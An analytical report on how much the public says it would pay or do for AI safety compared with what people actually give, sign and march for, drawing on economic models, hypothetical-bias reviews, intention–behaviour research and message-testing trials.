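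In the experiment reported in *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played a 100-round game for real money. Each round carried a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of "extinction", which meant losing everything they had earned and all chance to earn more. They could pay £0.02 to halve the risk in that round. For a player with £1 at stake, halving a 10% risk saves £0.05 on average, which is more than the price, but halving a 2.5% risk saves only £0.0125. Participants were willing to pay for protection, but they overinvested in reducing small risks, so their spending didn't match the size of the danger very well.

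### What people ought to pay, according to Charles Jones

Economists can also calculate a willingness to pay without asking anyone about AI. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of a statistical life, which American government agencies put at around $10 million. The figure reflects how people trade money against small risks. If 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 in extra pay for a one-in-10,000 risk of death, they receive $10 million in total, and on average one of them dies.

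Jones multiplies this value by a 1% risk of death from AI:

$10,000,000 × 1% = $100,000 per person

This is more than a year of US GDP per person, about $85,000, but it buys protection for perhaps 40 remaining years of life. If people spread the payment over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person. Over ten years, it comes to about 12%. Jones rounds these figures to between 5% and 10% of income.

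So far the sum assumes that the money removes the whole risk. To allow for spending that works less well, Jones uses the formula

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

where *s* is the share of GDP that society should spend and *δ* is the risk. *V* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by one year's consumption. The effectiveness term *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 0.01 for *η*, 1% for *δ* and 180 for *V*, the right-hand side is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

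Jones then builds a fuller model in which each extra dollar does less than the one before. In the baseline, Jones assumes that spending can at most halve a 1% risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, or about $13,400 per person per year. This counts only the lives of people living today. With a modest allowance for future generations, the share rises to 29.5%.

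How much society should spend depends heavily on how effective the spending is. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best share averaged 8.1%, but in a third of them it was zero. For example, if spending were only a fifth as effective as in the baseline, society should spend nothing. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds even larger sums for a more severe threat. In its model, a planner acting for society would give up at least 70% of a year's consumption to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction.

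These calculations estimate what people should pay if they treated AI like other risks to their lives, not what they say they would pay or do pay. A worker who accepts $1,000 for a one-in-10,000 risk wouldn't necessarily pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk, and most households couldn't. Some ordinary Americans might find Jones's figures outlandish. IFLScience reports that psychologists who studied apocalyptic beliefs classed spending 10% of American GDP on a threat as an "extreme action", alongside martial law and overthrowing the government.

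In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised Jones's work as bold but doubted several of its inputs. Lashkari wrote that the expert estimates of AI risk may be biased and that it is less clear than with Covid-19 what the money would buy. Lashkari put all American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP, so Jones's baseline would have society spend roughly 16 times as much on safety as on AI. Many safety proposals would also slow AI development, so society would give up some progress as well as money. Jones's calculation is a good argument that current spending is too low, but I wouldn't read 15.8% as a target.

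### Why larger stakes barely raise the amounts people state

Stated payments often barely rise with the size of the benefit, a finding economists call scope insensitivity. A person who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds may offer much the same to save 200,000. So if someone ran the survey on a testing institute and got $52 per household, that result would not by itself show that the public values AI safety at a tiny fraction of what Jones recommends.

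One explanation is that people asked for an amount express how strongly they feel about a problem rather than work out what a particular solution is worth. *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* supports this with a study in which respondents said how much they would pay to address 16 threats to health or the environment. The average amount for each threat was highly correlated with other measures of attitude, including a simple rating of the threat's importance. People also offered somewhat more when humans had caused the harm, which might slightly raise the amounts for AI.

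Suppose researchers tell one group that the institute would cut the risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and tell another group 0.5 points. If the average offers are $50 and $55, the second group is offering only 10% more for a benefit five times as large.

| Cut in the risk of death | Stated payment | Implied value of a statistical life | Payment at $10 million per life |
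|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $50 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.5 points | $55 | $11,000 | $50,000 |

So the same public seems to value a life at either $50,000 or $11,000, depending on which description people read. Neither figure would be a sound basis for policy. When the sums are large, limited budgets partly explain why offers don't rise in line with the benefit, since people can't pay more than they have. But budgets can't explain why people who can afford $55 don't offer more than that for a benefit five times as large. Respondents may doubt that any institute could cut the risk by half a percentage point.

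This matters most for extinction. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about a thousand times as many people as one that killed 8 million, but no household can multiply its offer by a thousand, and its concern may hardly grow. The findings by Coleman and colleagues fit this pattern. A 5% chance of losing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, which would outweigh almost any other problem if people multiplied the probability by the number of deaths. Most don't seem to do this, and reasoned arguments did little to change their priorities.

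For this reason, a survey on AI safety should ask different groups about different reductions in risk and publish the results for each group. If the amounts people would pay hardly differ between groups, the survey can still help show who supports the programme and which taxes they would tolerate, but governments shouldn't use its dollar figure to decide how much protection to buy.

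## What do people actually give and do for AI safety?

Far fewer people have given money or time to AI safety than say they want it. The largest counts so far are about 136,000 signatures on a public statement, 30,000 people who wrote to lawmakers, 2,200 donors to a single fund and 1,000 people on a march. These counts come from separate organisations, which mostly count their own supporters, so the same person may appear in several. Some groups have only recently started counting. PauseAI, which wants a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, has organised volunteers since 2023 but could not track how many took part in its campaigns until 2026.

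### Gifts of money

The best count of small donors is still the Emerging Challenges Fund's total of 2,171 for 2025. Even if all of them were American, they would be only about one in 124,000 US adults. Some may also have given because of the fund's other causes.

Charities that take gifts directly publish less information about them. The Center for AI Safety's *Help us mitigate AI risks* is an appeal for cash, shares and cryptocurrency, and it includes no figure for how many people have given. The charity's page on the donation website Every.org, *Center for AI Safety*, lists four donors and one supporter's fundraiser, which has raised $0 towards a first goal of $100. The charity surely has more than four donors, since most people would presumably give through its own site. The fundraiser may have raised nothing because it was put online without anyone being asked to give.

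FAR.AI has large funders but also asks for small donations. Its appeal, *Support our mission*, says that even a small donation "sends a powerful signal to our partners" that people care. The appeal doesn't give a donor count, which would make that signal much easier to interpret.

Tax returns don't show how much AI safety charities receive from small donors. American charities such as the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have to publish their total contributions each year, but not how many people gave. They also list large gifts, with the names removed. For many charities, "large" means more than 2% of the year's contributions, so one that raised $10 million could leave out a gift of $200,000. Subtracting the listed gifts from the total would therefore leave a mix of $50 donations and gifts from some very rich people.

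PauseAI (a separate organisation from PauseAI US) is the clearest example of a group working with little money. By its own account, it spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, across more than 15 countries. Coefficient Giving committed more than that per day, on average, in 2025. PauseAI doesn't say how much of its money came from small donors, but its French chapter has more than 100 paying members, one of the few counts of people who pay regularly.

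In mid-2026, PauseAI warned that its money would run out in October and that it needed $300,000 a year to survive. Six thousand people giving $50 each would have covered a year. But PauseAI appealed on forums read mainly by people already in the field, so the response couldn't show whether the wider public would give.

### Signatures and letters

Signing a statement is the easiest public act, and it has drawn the most people. *Cheat sheet*, a guide for people who lobby lawmakers about AI, reports that the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence had more than 136,000 signatures by spring 2026. Signers can live anywhere, but even if they were all American, they would make up only about one in 2,000 American adults.

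Petitions in the autumn of 2026 had an unusually good chance of attracting support. In September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described the alarm among lawmakers that week. On 10 September, a member of the public started *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, an open letter to Congress on Resistbot. The letter, which says Coxon's post had over 70 million views, had 1,577 signers by late September.

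Care2's petition on the same warnings, *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, did much better, with 29,455 signatures by late October. It had a few more weeks to collect them, but it probably did better mainly because Care2 runs a large petition site and can promote a petition to people who have signed others. In *Help increase momentum for the final week!* (2026), PauseAI Global celebrated 1,000 signatures across several countries in February, days before an international AI summit in India. The number of signatures may therefore depend as much on who is asking as on how worried people are.

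Writing to a lawmaker takes slightly more effort. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, reports that more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain used its online tools in 2025 to send their lawmakers over 160,000 messages, about five each. It has since reported a total of over 195,000 messages, but the increase may not mean that more people took part.

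These tools make writing very quick, and PauseAI's version produces a personalised email in under a minute. This helps explain the numbers, but also makes a message weak evidence of commitment. Still, quick messages are rare enough that some offices hardly notice the issue. When one PauseAI volunteer in Australia first met a politician's staff, the staff claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI with them.

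### Marches

PauseAI UK's first protest, in 2023, drew two people, as the group's director, Joseph Miller, recalls in Foot (2026), *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. A protest in summer 2025 drew a few dozen. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people on a march from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* also put the peak at about 300. Pull the Plug, a new group that helped organise the march, claimed 500 people attended over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards.

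In the largest march since then, on 21 November 2026, PauseAI supporters walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reports a turnout of about 1,000, while Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* says only "hundreds". A thousand people is about one British adult in 55,000. Turnout elsewhere is smaller. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) reports about 90 people at a rally in Berlin on 1 November, although the group has 15 local branches.

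The November march also allows a rough estimate of how many people who sign up go on to march. According to Foot, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days of the September warnings. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 5% of them marched two months later, and probably fewer, because some marchers must have joined earlier or not at all. Many of those who didn't march will have lived far from London.

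Turnout has grown quickly from a tiny base. It roughly tripled from February to November, which means it doubled about every five months. *One year of PauseAI UK* uses a more cautious rate in a scenario where protests double every seven months until a million people gather in Westminster. A reader objected that at this rate, 300 people in early 2026 would become only about 10,000 by February 2029. At the same rate, growing from November's 1,000 to a million would take ten doublings, or almost six years. I wouldn't put much weight on these projections, because the latest figure followed the biggest burst of news the movement has ever had.

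Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against superintelligent AI in 2025. One of them, Michael Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's office in London after finding a one-day PauseAI protest too easy to ignore. The same article gives one possible reason why protests stay small among committed supporters. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, thinks that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", and many of them work on the problem from inside companies and governments instead.

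### Why protests against data centres don't count

People also protest against the data centres that AI runs on. On the weekend of the February march, the group Global Action Plan coordinated several of these protests across Britain. Their turnout doesn't count as campaigning for AI safety, because the protesters had a different motive.

Someone who opposes a data centre next door wants to protect their own water supply, electricity bill or quiet street, so they get much of the benefit if they win. They may be satisfied if the company builds it fifty miles away, which would not reduce the risk from AI. A planning decision also has a date, a place and an outcome that a few dozen determined residents can change, while a treaty to pause AI has none of these. High turnout against data centres would show that people act when the harm is close and the goal is concrete, but not that they would march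 to prevent human extinction.

Motives are mixed within a single crowd too. On 5 December 2026, hundreds of people joined a "March Against the Machines" in London, organised by Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, notes placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us" alongside demands about data centres. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright, public services and the environment as reasons to march, but does not mention extinction. At the February march, a group of picture-book makers came because they feared that AI would replace them, and one had spent six hours making a flag about it. A director of PauseAI's Australian branch estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances. On that estimate, 1,000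 marchers may include only several hundred whose main concern is extinction, the risk that most AI safety research addresses.

### One letter writer for every 5,850 supporters

ControlAI's figure is the best one to set beside a poll, because it counts people and covers a full year. Take the roughly 65% of Americans who favoured an immediate pause in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll. Suppose, generously, that all 30,000 people who used ControlAI's tools that year were among America's 270 million adults:

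30,000 / 270,000,000 ≈ 0.011%, or one adult in 9,000

Among those 9,000 adults, about 5,850 favoured a pause and one wrote to a lawmaker through ControlAI. Much of the gap arises because the ratio counts all American adults, most of whom never saw ControlAI's tools. The charity worked with online video makers who had over 20 million subscribers between them, and *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* puts the charity's mailing list at more than 200,000 people.

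| Possible denominator | Size | 30,000 letter writers as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 270 million | 0.011% |
| Subscribers to the video makers' channels | 20 million | 0.15% |
| ControlAI's mailing list | 200,000 | 15% |

The right denominator would be the number of people who saw a request to write, which none of these figures measures. The channels' subscriber counts are too high, because many subscribers will have missed the video and some follow several of the channels. The mailing list's 15% may also be too high, because some people may have joined the list by using the tool to write. British people on the list seem less active. There are about 50,000 of them, and they have sent a little over 10,000 emails. If they averaged five each, like ControlAI's users as a whole, only about 4% have written.

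The comparison is unfair in other ways as well:

- The poll asked about a policy, not about writing to anyone, so the ratio isn't a level gap.
- Some people will have phoned, written without a tool or used another group's. ControlAI's count misses all of them.
- The messages concerned extinction from superintelligence. A person could want a pause because of unemployment and find that message off-putting.
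- Thirty thousand is the charity's own count of users, and it includes Britons, whom the calculation treats as Americans. Correcting for this would make the share smaller.

The first three make the ratio exaggerate any failure to act, and the last makes the ratio understate that failure. But even if only one in a hundred of the people who wrote to lawmakers about AI risk used ControlAI's tools, the total would be 3 million, or about 1% of adults. Most supporters of a pause have almost certainly not told a lawmaker that they support one.

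### Does giving nothing mean not caring?

A person who gives nothing may be insincere. But the absence of a gift tells us very little if almost all sincere people give nothing too. Suppose that 60% of adults are sincerely concerned and the other 40% merely say so. One in 1,000 of the sincere group donates, compared with one in 10,000 of the rest. If we pick someone who hasn't donated, the chance that they are sincere is

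(0.6 × 0.999) / (0.6 × 0.999 + 0.4 × 0.9999) ≈ 59.98%

We began at 60%, and learning that the person hasn't donated barely changes that estimate. We would learn more from this if many sincere people donated, but to do so they have to know about a charity and believe that giving is worthwhile.

The simplest explanation is that nobody has asked them. PauseAI gets about 200 volunteer applications a month and says newcomers arrive faster than it can take them in, which suggests that some willing people are still waiting for something to do. Events in September also support this explanation. In American polls, the share who thought AI was moving too fast hardly changed between February and late September. But the September news brought PauseAI UK tens of thousands of sign-ups in a few days. Although the polls and sign-ups come from different countries, the news seems to have prompted people who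 were already worried more than it created new worry.

Research on civil rights activism suggests that failing to act for a cause is poor evidence of insincerity. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who applied in 1964 to join Freedom Summer, a dangerous campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organising, not in the strength of their convictions.

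Others may think that a small gift is pointless, and for some charities that is a reasonable view. A $50 donation is one seven-millionth of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. In politics, *What AI companies want* reports that AI-related groups had raised more than $200 million for the 2026 elections. But $50 is a noticeable sum for an organisation with a budget of $200,000 a year. If this were the main explanation, informed small donors should prefer groups like PauseAI to those with billionaire backers.

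People may also leave donating to others, or think that governments and AI companies should pay. Both are good reasons not to donate, but neither is much of a reason not to sign a free petition asking the government to act. Only a tiny share of adults have signed one, so these two explanations can't fully explain why people do so little. Either most people never saw a petition, or they aren't concerned enough to spend a minute signing one.

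The explanations make different predictions, which researchers could check:

| If this is why people don't give | We should see |
|---|---|
| Nobody asked them | Many more gifts from people picked at random to receive a request than from similar people who get none |
| They don't know the organisations | More gifts when a charity they already trust passes on the request |
| Small gifts seem pointless | More gifts when the charity is small and shows what $50 would buy |
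| They leave the cost to others | Votes for a $50 tax on every household from people who won't donate $50 |
| They think companies should pay | Refusal of both the donation and the household tax, but support for a levy on AI companies |
| They don't care much | Few gifts, signatures or letters even when a trusted group asks directly |

People who think governments should pay might also vote for the household tax, so researchers would need to ask them for their reasons.

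The first test is the easiest to run. A charity could draw 20,000 names from a list of adults, write to a randomly chosen half, and count the donors in each group after three months. If 50 people who were sent a letter gave money and one person in the other group did, the letter would have increased the number of donors fiftyfold, but 99.5% of recipients would still have given nothing.

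## How far do stated intentions usually overstate action, and why?

In studies of other causes and of ordinary goods, people typically say they would pay 1.4 to 3 times what they actually pay. Nobody seems to have compared what people say they would give to AI safety with what they later give, so no equivalent ratio exists. The overstatement is probably much larger for AI safety, mainly because the studies of other causes and goods measured actual payments by asking each person to pay, whereas few people are ever asked to fund AI safety.

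### Stated and real payments

Economists usually measure hypothetical bias by making the same sale or appeal to two similar groups. One group says what it would pay, the other pays real money, and the researchers divide the first group's average by the second's. A ratio of 1 means that stated and real payments were equal on average. The goods have included hunting permits, pints of strawberries and, in one study of a church group, an electric juicer.

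Several reviews pool these experiments. *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) used 29 of them. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues) had stricter criteria, including only studies that reported amounts of money and used the same method for stated and real payments. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) selected 131 studies from over 500, and *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) collected 87.

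| Review | Evidence | Stated payment divided by real payment |
|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 studies | Mean about 3 |
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 comparisons from 28 studies | Mean 2.60, median 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 studies | About 2 on average |
| Atozou and colleagues | 462 comparisons from 87 studies | Mean 2.11, median 1.41 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few comparisons show very large overstatement. Ratios are prone to this because they have no upper limit but can't fall below zero. In Murphy and colleagues' data, they ranged from 0.76 to 25.08.

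A typical study finds a modest gap, but a few find a huge one. For public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay, one in ten of the ratios that Atozou and colleagues collected was above about 4. About a third of all their comparisons used some technique to make answers more realistic. Excluding those comparisons raises the mean to 2.52 and the median to 1.58. These figures are a better guide to ordinary polls.

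The real payments may also be higher than what people would pay outside a study. In Crane's *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (2018), Hu points out that a classroom set up as a shop is still an experiment, and that some participants know researchers are watching them. If they spend more than they would at home, the true gap is wider than twofold.

The gap between what people say they will pay and what they do pay is sometimes close to zero. In the strawberry study, the amounts people said they would pay were consistent with the amounts people paid when they could buy the fruit. An older review that Murphy and colleagues discuss found overstatement in 34 of 39 comparisons and none in the other five. Strawberries are cheap, familiar and available on the spot, so the strawberry result is weak evidence that people would give AI safety charities as much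 as they say they would.

In about 86% of the comparisons by Atozou and colleagues, one group of people stated an amount and a different group paid. The comparisons therefore measure how far average stated amounts exceed average payments, but mostly not how well a person's answer predicts what that person pays. When the same people state an amount and then pay, they may try to match their earlier answer, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

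### How well intentions predict behaviour

Psychologists have studied the prediction gap far more than economists have, mostly with health behaviour such as exercise, diet and screening. They ask people what they intend to do and later record what they did. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports that Paschal Sheeran's 2002 synthesis of 422 studies found an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour. The latest large review, in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025), found an average of 0.42 across 465 studies.

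A correlation of 0.42 between intention and action means that intentions help predict what people do, but with a lot of error. If half of a group intends to do something and half of the group does it, 71% of those who intended to do it will have done it, as will 29% of those who didn't intend to.

Much of this correlation comes from people who carry on as before. Someone who ran last week and intends to run next week probably will, but you could have predicted that from last week's run alone. When Conner and Norman control for past behaviour, the correlation falls to 0.22. Almost nobody has given to AI safety before, so habit can't make survey answers about first gifts more accurate.

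The correlation between stated intention and action is also limited when few people act. If 30% of a sample say they will donate and 1% do, the correlation can't exceed about 0.15, even if every donor had said they would donate. A low correlation in a future study of AI safety donations might therefore reflect how few people give more than how poorly the survey question predicts giving.

Most of the mismatch between intentions and behaviour comes from people who intend to act and don't, whom psychologists call "inclined abstainers". Much less of it comes from people who act without having intended to.

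Correlations can't show whether raising someone's intention makes them act, so researchers also run experiments. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), Webb and Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. The average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the untreated group on intention, but higher than only about 64% on behaviour.

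One later review found that a smaller share of the rise in intentions carried over into behaviour, and another found a larger share. In 11 experiments on exercise, intentions rose by 0.45 and behaviour by only 0.15, about a third as much. In 25 experiments on exercise or healthy eating, intentions rose by 0.64 and behaviour by 0.41, about two-thirds as much.

Even that may overstate how much intentions affect behaviour. Conner and Norman note that in another 15 experiments, the treatments changed intentions by only 0.07 standard deviations but changed behaviour by 0.20, so treatments must partly work in other ways, such as by making people more confident that they can act. Comparing those 15 experiments with the 47 suggests that each additional standard deviation of change in intentions came with only about 0.27 standard deviations of change in behaviour. This figure is rough because the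 two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways.

### Gifts to refugees, strangers and the climate

Studies of giving are more relevant to AI safety than studies of jogging, but fewer of them record both what people say they will do and what they do. In *Individual Determinants of Hypothetical Bias in Charitable Giving* (2025), 1,650 Americans read about a fictional charity that ran refugee camps. They tended to be more generous when asked about a hypothetical future gift than when asked for a real one immediately. The requests differed both in timing and in whether the money was real, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. But polls and fundraising appeals differ in the same two ways, so the comparison is realistic.

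The gap between hypothetical and real giving can disappear when the sums are small. In *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) asked 1,195 people in Britain to split £1 with an anonymous stranger. Some split real money and others imaginary money, but the amounts they gave didn't differ significantly, averaging about 42% overall. When the researchers repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 new people, those with real money were more selfish than those with imaginary money. The second sample was small, and people may treat a stranger in an experiment differently from a charity. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that someone who gives away a £1 bonus would also give £50 of their own money.

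*Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024) reports that 69% of nearly 130,000 people interviewed in 125 countries said they would contribute 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. In a separate sample of about 2,000 Americans, those who said yes to this question gave 43% more to a climate charity than those who said no, in a decision with up to $450 of real money at stake.

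This is good evidence that people who say yes are more generous. It doesn't show that 69% would pay, because nobody had to give up 1% of their income, which would be $50 a month for a household with a monthly income of $5,000. Some who said yes may have meant they would pay if everybody else did. Respondents who expected more of their compatriots to contribute were more willing themselves, but the average guess was that only 43% would.

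American donors also overestimate how much they already give. NonProfit PRO's *Average American Donor Thinks They Give More Than They Do* reports a Grey Matter Research survey of more than 1,100 donors. On average, they believed they gave about 4.6% of their household income to charity, but they actually gave 1.22%. Donors who base next year's plans on that belief will start with a figure almost four times too high.

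### Why people overstate

Stated intentions exceed action partly because people overstate their intentions when they answer the question, and partly because sincere plans later fail. Each cause should produce a different pattern in the data, although several can operate at once.

Survey respondents don't spend any money when they say they would donate, so they needn't think about rent or the other causes they would have to drop. If this contributes to overstatement, the overstatement should grow with the sum. The model by Murphy and colleagues fits this pattern, predicting roughly accurate answers at $10, a 50% overstatement at $21.50 and a doubling at $32.50. But chance could produce a similar pattern, because a study that happens to record unusually high stated payments will also have a high ratio of stated to actual payments. Crane also reports that students, who have little to spend,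 were no less reliable than other participants. A more direct test would be to ask people about several charities and check whether their promises add up to more than they could afford.

Saying yes to a charity also makes a person look good before they have given anything. If this is why people overstate their intentions, they should promise more to an interviewer than on an anonymous form, and the gap between promises and gifts should be widest among those who feel most pressure to be generous. The refugee study found that religiosity, education and race were all linked to promising a gift and then refusing a real one. Its author had predicted this from research on people who falsely claim to have voted. If the finding on education holds for AI safety, a charity that targets graduates because they sound willing in surveys may raise less than it expects.

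Other respondents *agree by habit* with whatever they read, even if they have already agreed with the opposite statement. Some people seem to have done this on regulation in the AIMS survey. The share saying yes should fall when a survey asks people to choose between two options instead. *Careless respondents* are easier to spot because they finish very fast, say they recognise organisations that don't exist, and give the same answer whether the price is $20 or $200.

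Careless reading can also hide the gap between hypothetical and real giving. In another study of 299 people, Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that only about 30% of those who read that payments were "hypothetical" understood that no real money was involved. Giving was more closely related to what people believed about payment than to the instructions. Many "hypothetical" answers may therefore come from people who think real money is at stake, which would make hypothetical giving look closer to real giving than it is.

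People who answer honestly and carefully can still misjudge what they will do. They may expect to have money to spare, then receive the appeal in the week their car breaks down. Intentions also change. One study that Conner and Norman cite found that intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable, but at only 0.27 among those whose intentions were not. When this is the cause, the gap between intention and action widens with time, and researchers can detect it by asking the same question twice, a month apart. Polls on AI risk taken just after alarming news seem especially vulnerable, since some of the intentions they record may fade as soon as the news coverage does.

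People can *forget* an intention within seconds. In an experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of healthy young participants forgot an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24% forgot when the experimenters divided their attention. A person who means to donate "sometime this year" has to remember for months. If forgetting is the main problem, a reminder with no new argument should bring in many gifts from people who had said they would donate and few from people who had said they wouldn't.

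The last reason is *friction*, the small obstacles between deciding and paying. A first-time donor to AI safety has to find a charity, check that it is real, choose an amount, fetch a card and complete a form. If 80% of people get through each of these five steps, only 33% finish. Visitors who leave a charity's donation page without paying may have been put off by friction, but some will have had second thoughts about the gift. Testing whether more visitors pay when the form is shorter would help separate the two explanations. Friction may also affect some groups more than others. The link between health intentions and behaviour is weaker among people in deprived circumstances, perhaps because the same act takes more of their time, money and effort.

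### From a survey answer to a number of donors

To turn a survey result into a forecast, a fundraiser needs to know how often people give after saying yes, and how often they give after saying no:

P(act) = P(yes) × P(act|yes) + P(no) × P(act|no)

P(act|yes) is the follow-through rate, or the probability that someone who said yes goes on to act. The numbers below are invented. Suppose 30% of American adults say they will give to an AI safety charity in the next year. If 3% of them do so, and 0.1% of those who said no give anyway, then

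P(act) = 0.30 × 0.03 + 0.70 × 0.001 = 0.0097

That is about 1% of adults, or 2.6 million people. In the next table, only the follow-through rate changes, with an assumed gift of $50 per donor.

| Follow-through rate | Share of adults who give | Donors | Total given | Stated share divided by real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.07% | 40.7 million | $2.0 billion | 2 |
| 10% | 3.07% | 8.3 million | $414 million | 10 |
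| 3% | 0.97% | 2.6 million | $131 million | 31 |
| 1% | 0.37% | 1.0 million | $50 million | 81 |
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 270,000 | $13.5 million | 300 |

The same 30% could therefore mean donations worth almost six times what Coefficient Giving committed to the field in 2025, or less than 4% of that amount. In the bottom row, people who said yes are no more likely to give than people who said no, so the survey question does not help identify donors.

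People who say no can make up a sizeable share of donors, even though very few of them give, because there are so many of them. If 1% of those who say yes give and 0.1% of those who say no do, the people who said no make up 19% of donors. If 0.5% of them gave, they would outnumber the donors who had said yes.

Dividing the 30% by a published ratio doesn't give a believable number of donors. Dividing by 3 gives 27 million and dividing by 1.4 gives 58 million, but the best count of small donors in the field is 2,171. The published ratios mostly compare amounts of money, while the 30% is a share of people. Murphy and colleagues left out 13 studies that reported only the share of people who said yes, because those studies gave no estimate in money.

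The ratios also assume that everyone gets the chance to pay. Outside an experiment, the follow-through rate depends on two things:

P(act|yes) = P(asked|yes) × P(act|yes and asked)

Suppose people give only when a charity asks them, and half of those who say they would give do so when asked, which is roughly the average in experiments. If charities ask only 2% of them, then 1% will give (0.5 × 0.02). An overstatement of 2 to 1 among people who are asked becomes 100 to 1 in the country as a whole. Most of that gap would come from charities not asking, so better survey questions wouldn't close it.

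The survey's wording can change the ratio even when nobody's behaviour changes. If 0.97% of adults give and 30% had said they *would* give, the ratio is 31. If the survey had asked whether they would *consider* giving, perhaps 60% would have said yes, and the ratio would be 62 with no change in donations. A ratio from a climate survey therefore depends on its wording as well as on how people feel about the climate.

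A charity could measure follow-through directly, but it would need a large sample. Suppose 300 of 1,000 adults surveyed say they would donate, and the true follow-through rate is 1%. The charity should expect three of those 300 to donate, but by chance it could easily see anywhere from none to seven, so its estimate could fall anywhere between 0% and 2.3%.

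## Which messages about AI risk make people willing to act?

In the two main tests of messages about AI risk, human extinction ranked last, behind harms closer to people's everyday lives, such as environmental damage and job losses. Only one of the tests collected signatures as well as opinions, and it isn't clear that its top-ranked message produced more signatures. There seems to be no published test of which messages raise the most donations for AI safety.

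### The Social Change Lab trial

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, tested which arguments about AI's harms make people most willing to act. The preregistered trial had 3,467 British participants and compared 11 arguments, on subjects including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction. The lab reports in *The data center fight is going global* (Waging Nonviolence, 2026) that environmental damage ranked first for willingness to act and extinction ranked last. Job losses ranked much lower than environmental damage, although they are the harm people mention most often without prompting.

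Online summaries of the trial give environmental damage a score of 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores are almost certainly relative to the highest one, rather than percentages of people willing to act. If they were percentages, the score for environmental damage would mean that every participant was willing, which is hard to believe. There are at least two ways to build such a relative scale.

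The researchers may have compared people who read each argument with people who read none, and set the largest difference at 100. If so, the scores give the order and relative spacing of the arguments, but not the size of any effect. For example, both columns of invented averages below produce the same scores. The averages are on a willingness scale from 1 to 7, where people who read no argument average 3.00.

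| Argument | Score | Average if messages matter a lot | Average if messages hardly matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 | 5.00 | 3.10 |
| Job losses | 58 | 4.16 | 3.06 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 | 3.76 | 3.04 |
| Extinction | 14 | 3.28 | 3.01 |

A campaign that switched its message from extinction to the environment would gain a great deal in the third column but less than a tenth of a point in the last.

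The scores may instead describe how closely people's worry about each harm goes with their willingness to act. Waging Nonviolence calls environmental impacts "the strongest predictor of willingness to act", and analysts often rank predictors on a scale that sets the strongest at 100. If the lab did this, the environmental result may reflect people who worry about the water and electricity AI uses and have already been on climate marches. An environmental message would then be good at finding existing activists, but it might not create new ones.

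The petition is the most valuable part of the trial. By the end, over a quarter of the participants, at least 867 people, had reportedly signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is a far larger share than the one American adult in 9,000 who, on a generous count, wrote to a lawmaker through ControlAI in 2025. The participants had just read about AI and had the petition in front of them, so the result fits the idea that many people do nothing because nobody asks them. However, signing was free and took very little time.

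The lab's article ranks the arguments by stated willingness but not by signatures. A campaigner choosing between messages would need the signature rate for each argument. If 26% signed after reading about extinction and 26% after reading about the environment, then the choice of argument affected stated willingness but not the number of signatures.

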